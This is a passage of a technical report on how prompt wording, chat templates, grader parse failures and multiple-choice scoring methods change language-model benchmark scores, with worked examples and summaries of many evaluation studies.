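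They also averaged each model's label probabilities over five templates. On a movie review sentiment test, this raised LLaMA-2-70B's average score from 83% with one template to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. Evidently the model could tell good reviews from bad ones, and its scores with many of the single templates understated that ability.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instruction instead. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the bad paraphrases by hand, and kept around 200 per task. Together with a set of paraphrases by human writers, the study covers 39 tasks and 20 models. The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how similar the model rankings were across paraphrases. W is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was between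 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. For 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases gave rankings that were more reversed than alike. On one task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models, but ninth after the instruction was reworded.

Some of their examples are hard to explain by a lack of ability. When asked which of two words rhymes with a third, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% with a comma before the two options and 85% with a colon there. Guessing would score about 50%, so either the comma made the model reliably pick the wrong word, which takes some knowledge of rhyme, or it changed the form of the reply so that the grading script no longer recognized the answer.

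### When the grader cannot read the reply

A parse failure is a reply from which the grader cannot extract an answer. Grading scripts usually search for a fixed pattern, such as a capital letter after "Answer:", so they miss "I'd go with the second one" even if the second one is right. Most testing programs count such a reply as wrong. Format can therefore affect the score by changing which answer the model gives or only how it writes that answer.

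Suppose a tester gives one model the same 200 questions in two formats, with these invented results:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable replies | 190 | 120 |
| Correct among the readable | 152 (80%) | 96 (80%) |
| Unreadable, marked wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Reported accuracy | 76% | 48% |

The accuracy falls by 28 points, although the model was right in 80% of its readable replies both times. The reported score is a product:

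accuracy = (share of readable replies) × (accuracy among readable replies)

For format A this is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and for format B it is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48.

However, the true accuracy in format B may not be 80%. It could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 80 unreadable replies contains a right answer, to 88%, if all of them do. Hard questions often lead to long, hedged replies that are difficult to parse. If that happened here, the readable replies come mostly from easier questions and 80% is too high. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of the replies the grader couldn't parse.

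A reply that the grader cannot read does not always contain a right answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) examined the 1.3% of replies that its parser could not read. Nearly half gave several contradictory answers, and the rest either buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated a character endlessly. The study left these replies out of its accuracy figures, which gives a model that got stuck a higher score than marking them wrong would. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) found that one Japanese evaluation suite marks unreadable replies as wrong, while another gives them an arbitrary label that is sometimes right by chance.

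The failure rate also varies a lot between tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the pattern-matching script failed on 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's replies to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A tester who checked only Llama-3 8B's ARC-Challenge replies would have missed the problem on GPQA. The rate varies between models too, and for one small model the script failed on over 97% of ARC-Challenge replies.

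Constrained decoding prevents unreadable replies by letting the model generate only text that fits a required pattern, such as a single digit. But the constraint is itself a format change and, like a badly placed colon, can make a model score below its ability. On a Japanese commonsense test, Sakai and colleagues found that it raised the chat version of Llama-2-13B from 38.5% to 54.0% but lowered the instruction-tuned LLM-jp-13B from 78.3% to 20.2%, about what guessing would give. LLM-jp-13B's instruction training had included data from the same family of Japanese tests, so the model had probably learned to answer in a particular form that the constraint ruled out.

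### How much parse failure explains

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured both the readability and the accuracy of replies. The study used questions from seven common tests and five wrappers, which are templates that keep the question but change the layout and the required form of the answer. The wrappers asked for the bare answer, JSON (a strict data format that programs read), labelled fields, labelled fields between a begin and an end marker, or some reasoning followed by the answer. Each of four post-trained models answered 200 questions per test, five times in each wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies.

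The Format Sensitivity Index is the format spread over these five wrappers. The Parseability Sensitivity Index is the same calculation with the share of readable replies in place of accuracy. Averaged over the seven tests, in percentage points, they were:

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
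| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did worst with JSON. The instructions ruled out markdown (simple text markup), but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with a markdown code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code. The grader could read only 2.8% of its replies, and its accuracy was 0.7%. This is a real failure for a company whose software needs bare JSON, but the accuracy figure is useless as a measure of how much science or arithmetic Phi-4 knows.

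Across all 140 combinations of model, test and wrapper, accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of replies the grader could read. In a regression that controlled for model, test and wrapper, Mehta found that a ten-point fall in this share went with an 8.2-point fall in accuracy. The share of readable replies explained 82% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors left unexplained.

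Part of this relationship is built into the scoring, because an unreadable reply counts as wrong and accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of readable replies. The size of the effect is more informative. The regression slope was close to the 0.8 that the product formula would give if wrappers affected only readability and the models got about four in five of their readable answers right. This is consistent with most of the wrapper effect coming from readability. Mehta found that some wrappers raised accuracy even when nearly every reply was already readable, so readability doesn't explain the whole effect.

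This finding may not apply to newer models, since all four models tested date from 2024. The study also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning when the wrapper called for it before the answer. With a longer limit, the models might have produced fewer unreadable replies and gained more from reasoning, and readability would then explain less.

### Is format sensitivity mostly a grading error?

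Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Developers post-train models on instructions in many styles, so it would be odd if a new phrasing made them perform worse. They think the models mostly give the same answer in different words, which the scoring rule counts as different answers.

To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the results in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it extracted an answer and matched it against the reference. In the other method, a second language model read each full reply and judged whether it meant the same as the reference answer.

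The contrast was clearest for Google's Gemma-2-9B. With rigid scoring, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Older models showed a similar pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 37% with rigid scoring and 56% with the judge, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, and a different judge model gave nearly the same scores. However, a carefully written rule can do as well as a judge model. On a mathematics test, where the rigid method used algebra software to recognize equivalent answers, model rankings were as stable with it as with the judge.

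These results are good evidence that average scores on such tests are steadier than they look. The cause is less clear, because on multiple-choice questions Hua and colleagues changed more than the grader. Comparing option probabilities forces the model to answer immediately, whereas the judge scored a reply that the model wrote freely, possibly with some reasoning before the choice. Being able to write freely may account for part of the gain.

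The judge also didn't make the rankings stable on every benchmark. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's higher GPQA figure, 0.90, includes three commercial models, and adding models of clearly different strength makes rankings look more stable.

Individual answers changed more often than the averages suggest. The human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their verdict was the same every time for 86% of the ARC questions but for only 52% of the questions in GPQA, the harder benchmark. On nearly half the GPQA questions, rewording the prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Random sampling can't explain them, because the models always chose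 the most likely next token, and neither can rigid scoring, because people read the replies.

Sclar and Voronov mostly scored models by ranking the probabilities of valid answers. With that method no reply could be unreadable, yet format clearly moved the probabilities. This doesn't refute the argument, because Hua and colleagues count that method among the rigid ones, and neither earlier study had a judge read free replies. The models might still have given steadier answers if allowed to write them out.

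Sclar and colleagues also scored free replies by checking whether they began with the expected answer. The median spread was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, well above the spread from ranking probabilities. For Falcon-7B, a small open model, accuracy correlated at over 0.93 with the share of replies that matched any valid option. This is the pattern Hua and colleagues would predict. The same objection applies to Mizrahi's reasoning tasks, which the study graded by exact string matching, and to the rhyming result of 8%.

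The argument holds up well for post-trained models' average scores on questions that are easy or moderately hard for them, but less well for individual hard questions. Neither side has tested it properly on base models, which matter most for comparing documents with chat.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Small formatting changes have little effect on newer models in most tests where prompts are short and the grader can read the replies. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Gemma-3 answered multiple-choice questions about images in 16 formats, each with a different combination of option label and punctuation. The grader could read every reply, and accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 78.1%. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found no notable difference between separating list items with commas, semicolons or vertical bars.

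Reasoning seems to help as well. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the capitals in a prompt, for example by writing the relevant words in upper case and everything else in lower case. This shifted the models' attention weights, which set how much each token affects the processing of the others, and sometimes made models without reasoning less accurate. The two reasoning models tested on text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, were less sensitive to the change, which the researchers attribute to the reasoning these models do before answering.

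A ten-point gap between document and chat formats would therefore stand out from ordinary format variation for a recent model with a short question and a tolerant grader, but not for a LLaMA-2 model.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models on facts about an invented universe. The same facts appeared as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, in prompts of nominally 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every format. Scores this high leave almost no room for format to make a difference, so an easy test can make a model look more robust to format changes than it is.

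Scores differed between formats near the models' limits. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other three formats. The plain version was the shortest, so length can't explain its low score. Each score comes from only 20 questions asked three times. Gemini's gaps of 5 and 7 points amount to three or four replies and mean little, but Haiku's gap of 48 points is much too large to dismiss. No format was best throughout. Plain text scored lowest for Haiku at 128,000 tokens but highest for Sonnet at 512,000.

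In a second experiment, the models wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked whether they followed each one. Scores for Markdown and plain text mostly differed by a couple of points, and never by more than about five. With 40 or more rules, the share that Gemini followed was 11 to 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were written as plain lines. Many of the affected replies contained only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules, with no essay.

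Eliav also found that at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet answered 87% of the recall questions correctly from plain text and 67% from markdown. In three quarters of its wrong answers from markdown, it said it had insufficient information. Those replies were readable and the fact was in the prompt, so neither a better parser nor a judge model would fix this failure. The format changed how often the model declined to answer, and a score that counts only right and wrong answers can't separate that from a failure to find the fact.

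## The chat template, separated from chat training

Comparisons of a base model with its chat version usually vary both the weights and the template. Testers can isolate the template's effect by keeping the weights fixed and sending the same question with and without it. The difference in scores has ranged from half a point to 69 points, with one format scoring 69% and the other zero.

### What a template adds

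*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model has only a few special tokens, which mark the beginning and end of a text or serve as padding. The markers that separate chat messages are added to these.

Some templates also add ordinary sentences. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces three templates. Qwen2.5's identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Llama 3.1's lists December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff and 26 July 2024 as today's date. A raw prompt contains none of this, so tests with and without a template can differ in the information in the prompt as well as in the tokens around it.

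### The same prompt with and without a template

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the chat template on six post-trained models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They had to decide whether to use chat templates when reproducing a method that improves a model's answers by skipping or repeating some of its layers (the processing steps inside the network).

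Their prompt was a short document that began with an instruction to give only the final answer, inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, so that the grader could find it. A solved example followed (1+1, with 2 in the box), then the same instruction again, the real question and the word "Answer:". They gave each model this text both raw and as a single user message inside its chat template. The 200 questions came from DART-Math, a collection of school and competition problems.

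| Model | Drop (points) | Raw text | In the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0 | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.0 | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 15.5 | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5 | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 34.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy fell for all six models, but by only one question for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen2.5-3B, so those two drops could easily be chance. The three largest drops are far too big to be chance, and they are well above the 7.5-point median spread that Sclar and colleagues found when they varied only the details of a format.

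For the two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen1.5-MoE, the template version also added a system message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the template. The system message can't explain the two largest drops, which were in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B, because neither model had one added.

### A document inside a message

The chat template hurt these models even though all of them had learned to answer questions inside one. A likely reason is that Westerhoff and colleagues stopped every reply after 50 tokens. A chat model that starts to explain its working can run out of tokens before it reaches the box, and the grader then marks the answer wrong.

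Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They tested 10,000 questions with a different chat prompt that asked for a boxed answer and no explanation. Qwen3-8B scored 5.1%, and 91.2% of its replies contained no box. When the software wrote the opening of the reply for the model, almost every reply contained a box and the score rose to 31.6%. Qwen1.5-MoE rose from 2.0% to 15.6% with the same change. The weights, template, questions and grader were the same in both versions, so most of the missing accuracy must have come from replies the grader couldn't read.

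Where the solved example appears also seems to matter a lot. Another version presented 1+1 as an earlier user question and the boxed 2 as the assistant's reply, then sent the real question as a new message. With this layout, Qwen3-32B scored 51.4%, compared with 34.8% for the raw document on the same 10,000 questions. The other five models scored 0.4 to 6.1 points lower with the chat version than with the raw document. Llama-3.2-3B, which had lost 18 points in the smaller test, lost only 0.4.

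The wording and the grader differed between these two prompts, so the comparison is rougher than the one in the table. Still, it suggests that most of the large losses came from putting a whole document into one message. The document ends with "Answer:", so the text that would naturally come next is the answer. But in the chat template, a marker closes the user's message right after that word and another opens the assistant's turn, so the model begins a reply in its usual style instead of completing the document.

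Even the gain for Qwen3-32B came largely from more replies having a boxed answer. With the raw document, 38.6% of its replies had no box, compared with 0.2% in the chat version. Among the replies with a box, about 57% were right with the raw document and 52% in chat. This doesn't show that the raw format was better, because the boxed replies to the raw document came mostly from easier questions. The model may have been about equally able in both formats.

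Testing software can create the same problem automatically. Many older tests consist of few-shot documents written for base models, and lm-evaluation-harness can either put such a document into one user message or split the examples into alternating messages. A tester who turns on the chat template without checking this setting may get scores like those in the table. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) reformatted all their benchmarks for chat before testing five finance models they had built from chat models.

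### Reasoning that depends on the template

A raw prompt can put a post-trained model at a disadvantage too. Developers train many reasoning models to write their reasoning at the start of the assistant's turn, between two special markers. If the prompt is a raw document that ends with "Answer:", the most likely continuation is an answer, and the model may skip the reasoning it would have done in a chat. Its score on hard problems could then fall substantially, for the same reason that GPT-5-chat solved far fewer chess puzzles than GPT-5.

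The six-model comparison could not have detected such a loss, because Westerhoff and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode and set a 50-token limit that would have left little room for reasoning anyway. Their results show which format works better for quick answers. With a limit of several thousand tokens, the template might well have come out ahead.

A model may still reason without the chat template. Qwen3-32B often began working through a problem when given the raw document, even though the prompt asked for only the answer. It ran out of tokens before giving a boxed answer on 8% of the easiest questions and 75% of the hardest. On a test with a longer token limit, this reasoning would probably have raised its score.

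### Base models in a chat template

A base model's training data may contain no examples of the template's special tokens in use. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat tokens, so they used raw prompts for that model. A test in chat format would have revealed almost nothing about this model's knowledge.

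Other base models cope better with a template, but it can still cost them a lot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, with up to 3,000 tokens per reply. They used four formats:

- The R1 template, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1-Zero, describes in plain English a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. It asks for tags around the reasoning and the answer.
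- The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's chat tokens and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.
- The few-shot prompt shows four solved examples.
- With no template, the model receives only the question.

| Format | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
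| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| No template | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7B model solved 69% when given only the question and none when the R1 template surrounded the question. The R1 template is mostly ordinary English, yet it lowered the score more than Qwen's chat tokens did, so unfamiliar special tokens can't be the only reason a template lowers a score.

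The bare question worked surprisingly well, since a base model might be expected to continue it with another question. Liu and colleagues tested models on 500 problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply answered the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template than without one. The Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every time.

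Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers. The pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math did include question-and-answer pairs of the kind used to train chat models. If they are right, a bare question is a format these models saw in pretraining, and the result doesn't mean that base models in general do best without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, had the lowest answering rate of all when it received only the question.

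### How a low starting score inflates a training gain

A badly chosen format can also make later training look more effective than it is. Many researchers start from a base model and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which in this case rewards the model when its final answer is correct. They report the difference between the scores before and after. If the starting format hid some of the model's ability, part of that difference is only the recovery of what was already there:

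S_after − S_start = (S_after − S_best) + (S_best − S_start)

S_start is the score the researchers reported for the model before training, and S_best is the score the same untrained model gets with a better format. The first term on the right is what training added beyond the better format. The second term is the ability the untrained model already had but didn't show in the starting format.

Liu and colleagues measured this by training the 1.5B model separately with each template. With a suitable set of training questions, all versions averaged about 40% after training. The apparent gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template. With the Qwen-Math template, training on grade-school problems alone nearly doubled the score on the much harder test problems. The easy problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so Liu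 and colleagues conclude that training mostly reinforced ways of reasoning it already had.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on RL for reasoning. In their post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, they argue that most of the papers underestimated the starting model's performance. One was *Spurious Rewards*, which reported large gains even from random rewards. It listed a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A standardized evaluation by other researchers had put the same model at 64.3%, and two further papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%.

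Adding the reported gains to 49% gives the final scores, which can then be compared with the higher starting score:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Final score | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8% | 13.5 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 | 75.5% | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| Correct answers, one training question | 24.4 | 73.4% | 9.1 |
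| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | 70.4% | 6.1 |
| The right format | 16.4 | 65.4% | 1.1 |

Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% for the same untrained model without a template. Compared with that score, every gain shrinks by more than half. The gain from rewarding the right format almost vanishes, as one would expect if training mainly taught the model to answer in a form the grader could read. The random rewards added 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error of a 500-question test. The reported starting score of 49% is close to the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues got with the Qwen-Math template, so the choice of template may explain why it was so far below 69.0%.

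One reader of the post objected that the two starting scores came from different test set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the scores after training, and if it raised them by the same 15 points, the original gains would be correct. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should retest all the models under the same conditions, but said that to their knowledge the papers hadn't released the trained weights. The corrected gains in the table are therefore probably too low, and the reported ones too high. A model trained to answer in one format should gain less from a better one, so the true values may well be nearer the corrected ones.

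The problem also occurs outside RL. Westerhoff and colleagues studied a layer-skipping method in which a small network chooses which layers to run for each question, and for which the original study had reported gains. With the original prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.1%, because 99.5% of its replies had no boxed answer. Adding 1+1 as a solved example raised the score to 22.6%. Qwen3-8B often copied the placeholder word from the instruction into the box instead of giving an answer. On the original study's questions, the network helped only where the prompt caused these formatting failures, and it no longer improved any model once the prompt included the solved example. A single fixed choice of layers had also repaired the format better than the network did.

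### Memorized questions

Treating the higher score as the better measure of ability, as this report has done so far, is a mistake if the raw format helps a model remember the test. Questions from public benchmarks often end up in pretraining data along with their answers, and a model should recall them most easily when the prompt looks like the text that contained them. A chat template could then lower the score by making recall harder, without hiding any mathematical skill.

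Memorization is a serious worry for Qwen2.5-Math, because a model pretrained on questions joined to answers could easily memorize a test. MATH, the source of the MATH-500 problems, has been public since 2021. Across five tests, nearly two thirds of the 1.5B model's total gain from using no template instead of the Qwen-Math template came from MATH-500, as we would expect if the model had memorized it. But the 7B model gained about 18 points on both MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a newer collection of harder problems.

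The gains from random rewards could have the same explanation. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, but they might shift it towards a style of answering in which it recalls more. The *Spurious Rewards* paper found that its strange rewards often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, models from other developers. Either memorization by Qwen or a real mathematical skill that only the Qwen models had could explain this. *Mirage or Method?*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that it remains unclear when such surprising results hold.

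Qwen2.5 models lose accuracy when researchers alter familiar problems so that the known answer no longer fits, though altered problems can also be harder. Researchers could separate memory from skill more cleanly by using both formats to ask questions written after the developer collected its pretraining data. If the raw format still helps, memory of the test can't be the reason. The five tests that Liu and colleagues used were all public by the time Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math, so their results can't separate memory from skill.

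Memorization is a less likely explanation for the results of the six-model comparison. Its questions also came from old public collections, but the raw prompt had its own section markers and repeated instructions, so it probably didn't resemble anything in the pretraining data. The unreadable replies are a better explanation.

### Crossing the weights with the format

Changing the template on one set of weights still doesn't reveal what chat training did. For that, a tester needs a crossed design, in which the base model and the post-trained model each take the test in both formats. This gives four scores:

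| | Raw text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Post-trained model | C | D |

The usual comparison is between A and D, where each model has the format that suits it. The difference combines two effects:

D − A = (C − A) + (D − C)

C − A is the effect of post-training when both models get raw text, and D − C is the effect of the template on the post-trained model. A tester could instead measure B − A, the effect of the template on the base model, and D − B, the effect of post-training when both models get the template. Both pairs add up to D − A, but the individual effects may differ. If C − A and D − B differ, the effect of post-training depends on the format, and no single number describes it. The chess experiments did not measure all four conditions for the same pair of models.

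Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran this design on a large scale. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained open-weight models on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games:

- In the bargaining game, people accepted or rejected a proposed division of a sum of money (1,788 decisions).
- In the persuasion game, they decided whether to trust a seller and buy a product of unknown quality (3,180 decisions).
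- In the negotiation game, they accepted a price, refused it or traded with someone else (1,182 decisions).
- In two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, they chose between two options in each of ten rounds (3,900 decisions).

The opponents were language models or strategies derived from one. The players in the first three games didn't know this, and those in the repeated games knew only that it was possible.

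Each prompt explained the rules and the person's role and gave the history of the game so far. It ended with an unfinished piece of JSON:

> {"decision": "

The model did not write a reply. Shapira and colleagues read the probability of each possible decision as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. With two options, this gives:

p(accept) = P("accept") / (P("accept") + P("reject"))

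They then calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and the real decisions. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison for that pair and game family. They excluded a pair from a family if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the probability, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. This left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons in the main test.

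| Format | Base wins for each post-trained win | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its usual format | 9.7 | 91% |
| Raw text for both | 5.0 | 83% |
| Chat template for both | 5.3 | 84% |

Post-trained models are used with the chat template, and base models are suited to raw text. Base models won about five times as often with both formats, so a more familiar prompt alone can't explain their advantage. Most of it must come from how post-training changed the weights.

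Format also seems to have contributed. The base models' share of wins was seven or eight points higher when each model had its usual format, so Shapira and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the advantage lies in the weights and not in the format. The size of the format's contribution is uncertain because the filters may have let different pairs through in each condition.

The 9.7 to 1 ratio also depends on the filters. Without filtering, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. The ratio doesn't measure how large the wins were. Many of the pairs are closely related (32 of the 120 are Qwen models), so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent pairs would be. But base models won most comparisons at every filter setting the researchers tried.

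Unreadable answers can't explain these results. In the bargaining game, both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave at least 99% of the probability to the decision words. But the base version's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the human decisions, while the post-trained version's had almost none (−0.03).

Base models did well with a chat template even though Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish, because the tests required very different things. Shapira and colleagues needed only one word from the model, immediately after a piece of JSON that made the form of the answer obvious. A base model can supply that word without being able to write a coherent reply in the assistant's turn.

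### Where post-trained models did better

The advantage reversed in simpler situations. In the first round of the bargaining game, before the players had any history with each other, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and base models won 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though those margins are small enough to be chance.

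Two other datasets showed the same reversal more clearly. One contained about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 games that people played only once. Post-trained models won 57 of the 71 comparisons and led in all 12 types of game. The other dataset had 1,001 choices between two lotteries, with no opponent, and post-trained models won 62 to 28.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by saying that post-training teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, which moves its predictions towards what people should do. In a simple game played once, people often behave much as theory recommends. Human choices in the one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to this equilibrium than the base models' were (0.41 against 0.28 on average). Over many rounds,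 however, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, so a model that expects reasonable behaviour will often be wrong.

One-shot games are also common in textbooks, and post-training may strengthen the textbook answer. Either way, the reversal makes it hard to argue that chat training or the template causes a general loss of ability, which should also have hurt the post-trained models on the one-shot games and lotteries.

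Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, found that the post-trained model did better than the base model even when both received raw text. The test used 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse reply to the same request. A model was right if it gave the better reply a higher average probability per token.

| Qwen2.5 model size | Base | Post-trained |
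|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3B | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7B | 72.6% | 77.1% |

The differences for the two smaller sizes are within the margin of error, but those for the larger sizes are fairly reliable. Recognizing a good reply is close to what post-training teaches, so it makes sense that the skill appears without the template. Raw text doesn't automatically favour base models. Whether post-training helps or hurts depends heavily on the task, and a tester can't use a crossed design on human decisions to predict results in mathematics or chess.

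### Why base models failed on some prompts

Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt, for example by asking the model to act as an expert, a selfish player or an outside observer. Ten versions, including the original, gave enough usable data from the bargaining and negotiation games. Base models won 959 of the 1,003 comparisons across these versions, so the persona or point of view hardly affected the result.

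Four other versions failed. One removed the dialogue and left only the numbers. The other three replaced the unfinished JSON with ordinary text, ending the prompt with "The decision is:", "Answer: " or just "I". Base models put about 90% of the probability on the decision words with the JSON, but less than 10% with "Answer: " or "I". "The decision is:" did slightly better than those two, but too few pairs passed the filters for a comparison.

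The reason is probably how many continuations each ending allows. After the JSON, almost nothing but a decision word fits. After "I", a person in a bargaining dialogue might say "I think", "I would" or "I'm sorry", and a base model gives each some probability. The version with "Answer: " also ends in a space, and a trailing space had already made open models perform worse in the chess tests.

Rescaling can hide how little probability a model gives to the two possible answers. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 5% and "reject" 3%, the rescaled prediction is a 62.5% chance that the person will accept, even though 92% of the probability went to other words. This is why Shapira and colleagues checked the total probability of the two answers before using the predictions. If they had tried only the plain-language endings, they would have had to discard most of their base models, even though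 the same models predicted people's decisions better than the chat models did once the prompt ended in JSON.

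## Multiple choice: finishing a sentence or picking a letter

Shapira and colleagues took their predictions of people's decisions directly from the model's next-token probabilities. Testers can score multiple-choice exams the same way, which avoids parse failures, but they still have to choose whether to compare the probabilities of the answers themselves or of the letters that label them. On some tests, this choice changes the average score by more than 30 points.

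### How the two methods work

In letter scoring, the model receives the question as it would look on an exam sheet:

> Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
>
> A. oxygen
>
> B. carbon dioxide
>
> C. carbon monoxide
>
> Answer:

The testing program compares the probabilities the model gives A, B and C as the next token and takes the most probable letter as its answer. To do well, the model has to find the right option and connect it to its letter.

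In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves the options out:

> Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
>
> Answer:

The program adds "oxygen" to the end and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. It does the same for each of the other options, which never appear together in one prompt, and picks the option with the highest score.

Every extra token makes the product smaller, so raw probabilities favour short answers. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the logarithm and dividing by the length of the answer. For a question q and an answer a made of tokens t₁ to tₘ:

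score(a) = (1/L(a)) · Σ ln P(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 1 to m

L(a) is the number of tokens or the number of characters in the answer. With invented probabilities, the example works out like this:

| Option | First token | Second token | Product | Log of product | Log per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.20 | – | 0.200 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 | −1.95 | −0.97 |
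| carbon monoxide | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.006 | −5.12 | −2.56 |

Without normalization, the program picks oxygen, which is wrong. Normalizing changes the pick to carbon dioxide, because "dioxide" is almost certain after "carbon", which raises the average. The same effect can make the program pick a wrong answer that ends in predictable words.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four scoring rules on 15 base models: no normalization, dividing by the number of tokens, dividing by the number of characters, and dividing an option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:". Brown and colleagues had used the last rule on some tests. It helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". This rule gave the best score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Dividing by characters was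 best for all 15 on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short text.

### Exams favour letters and stories favour cloze

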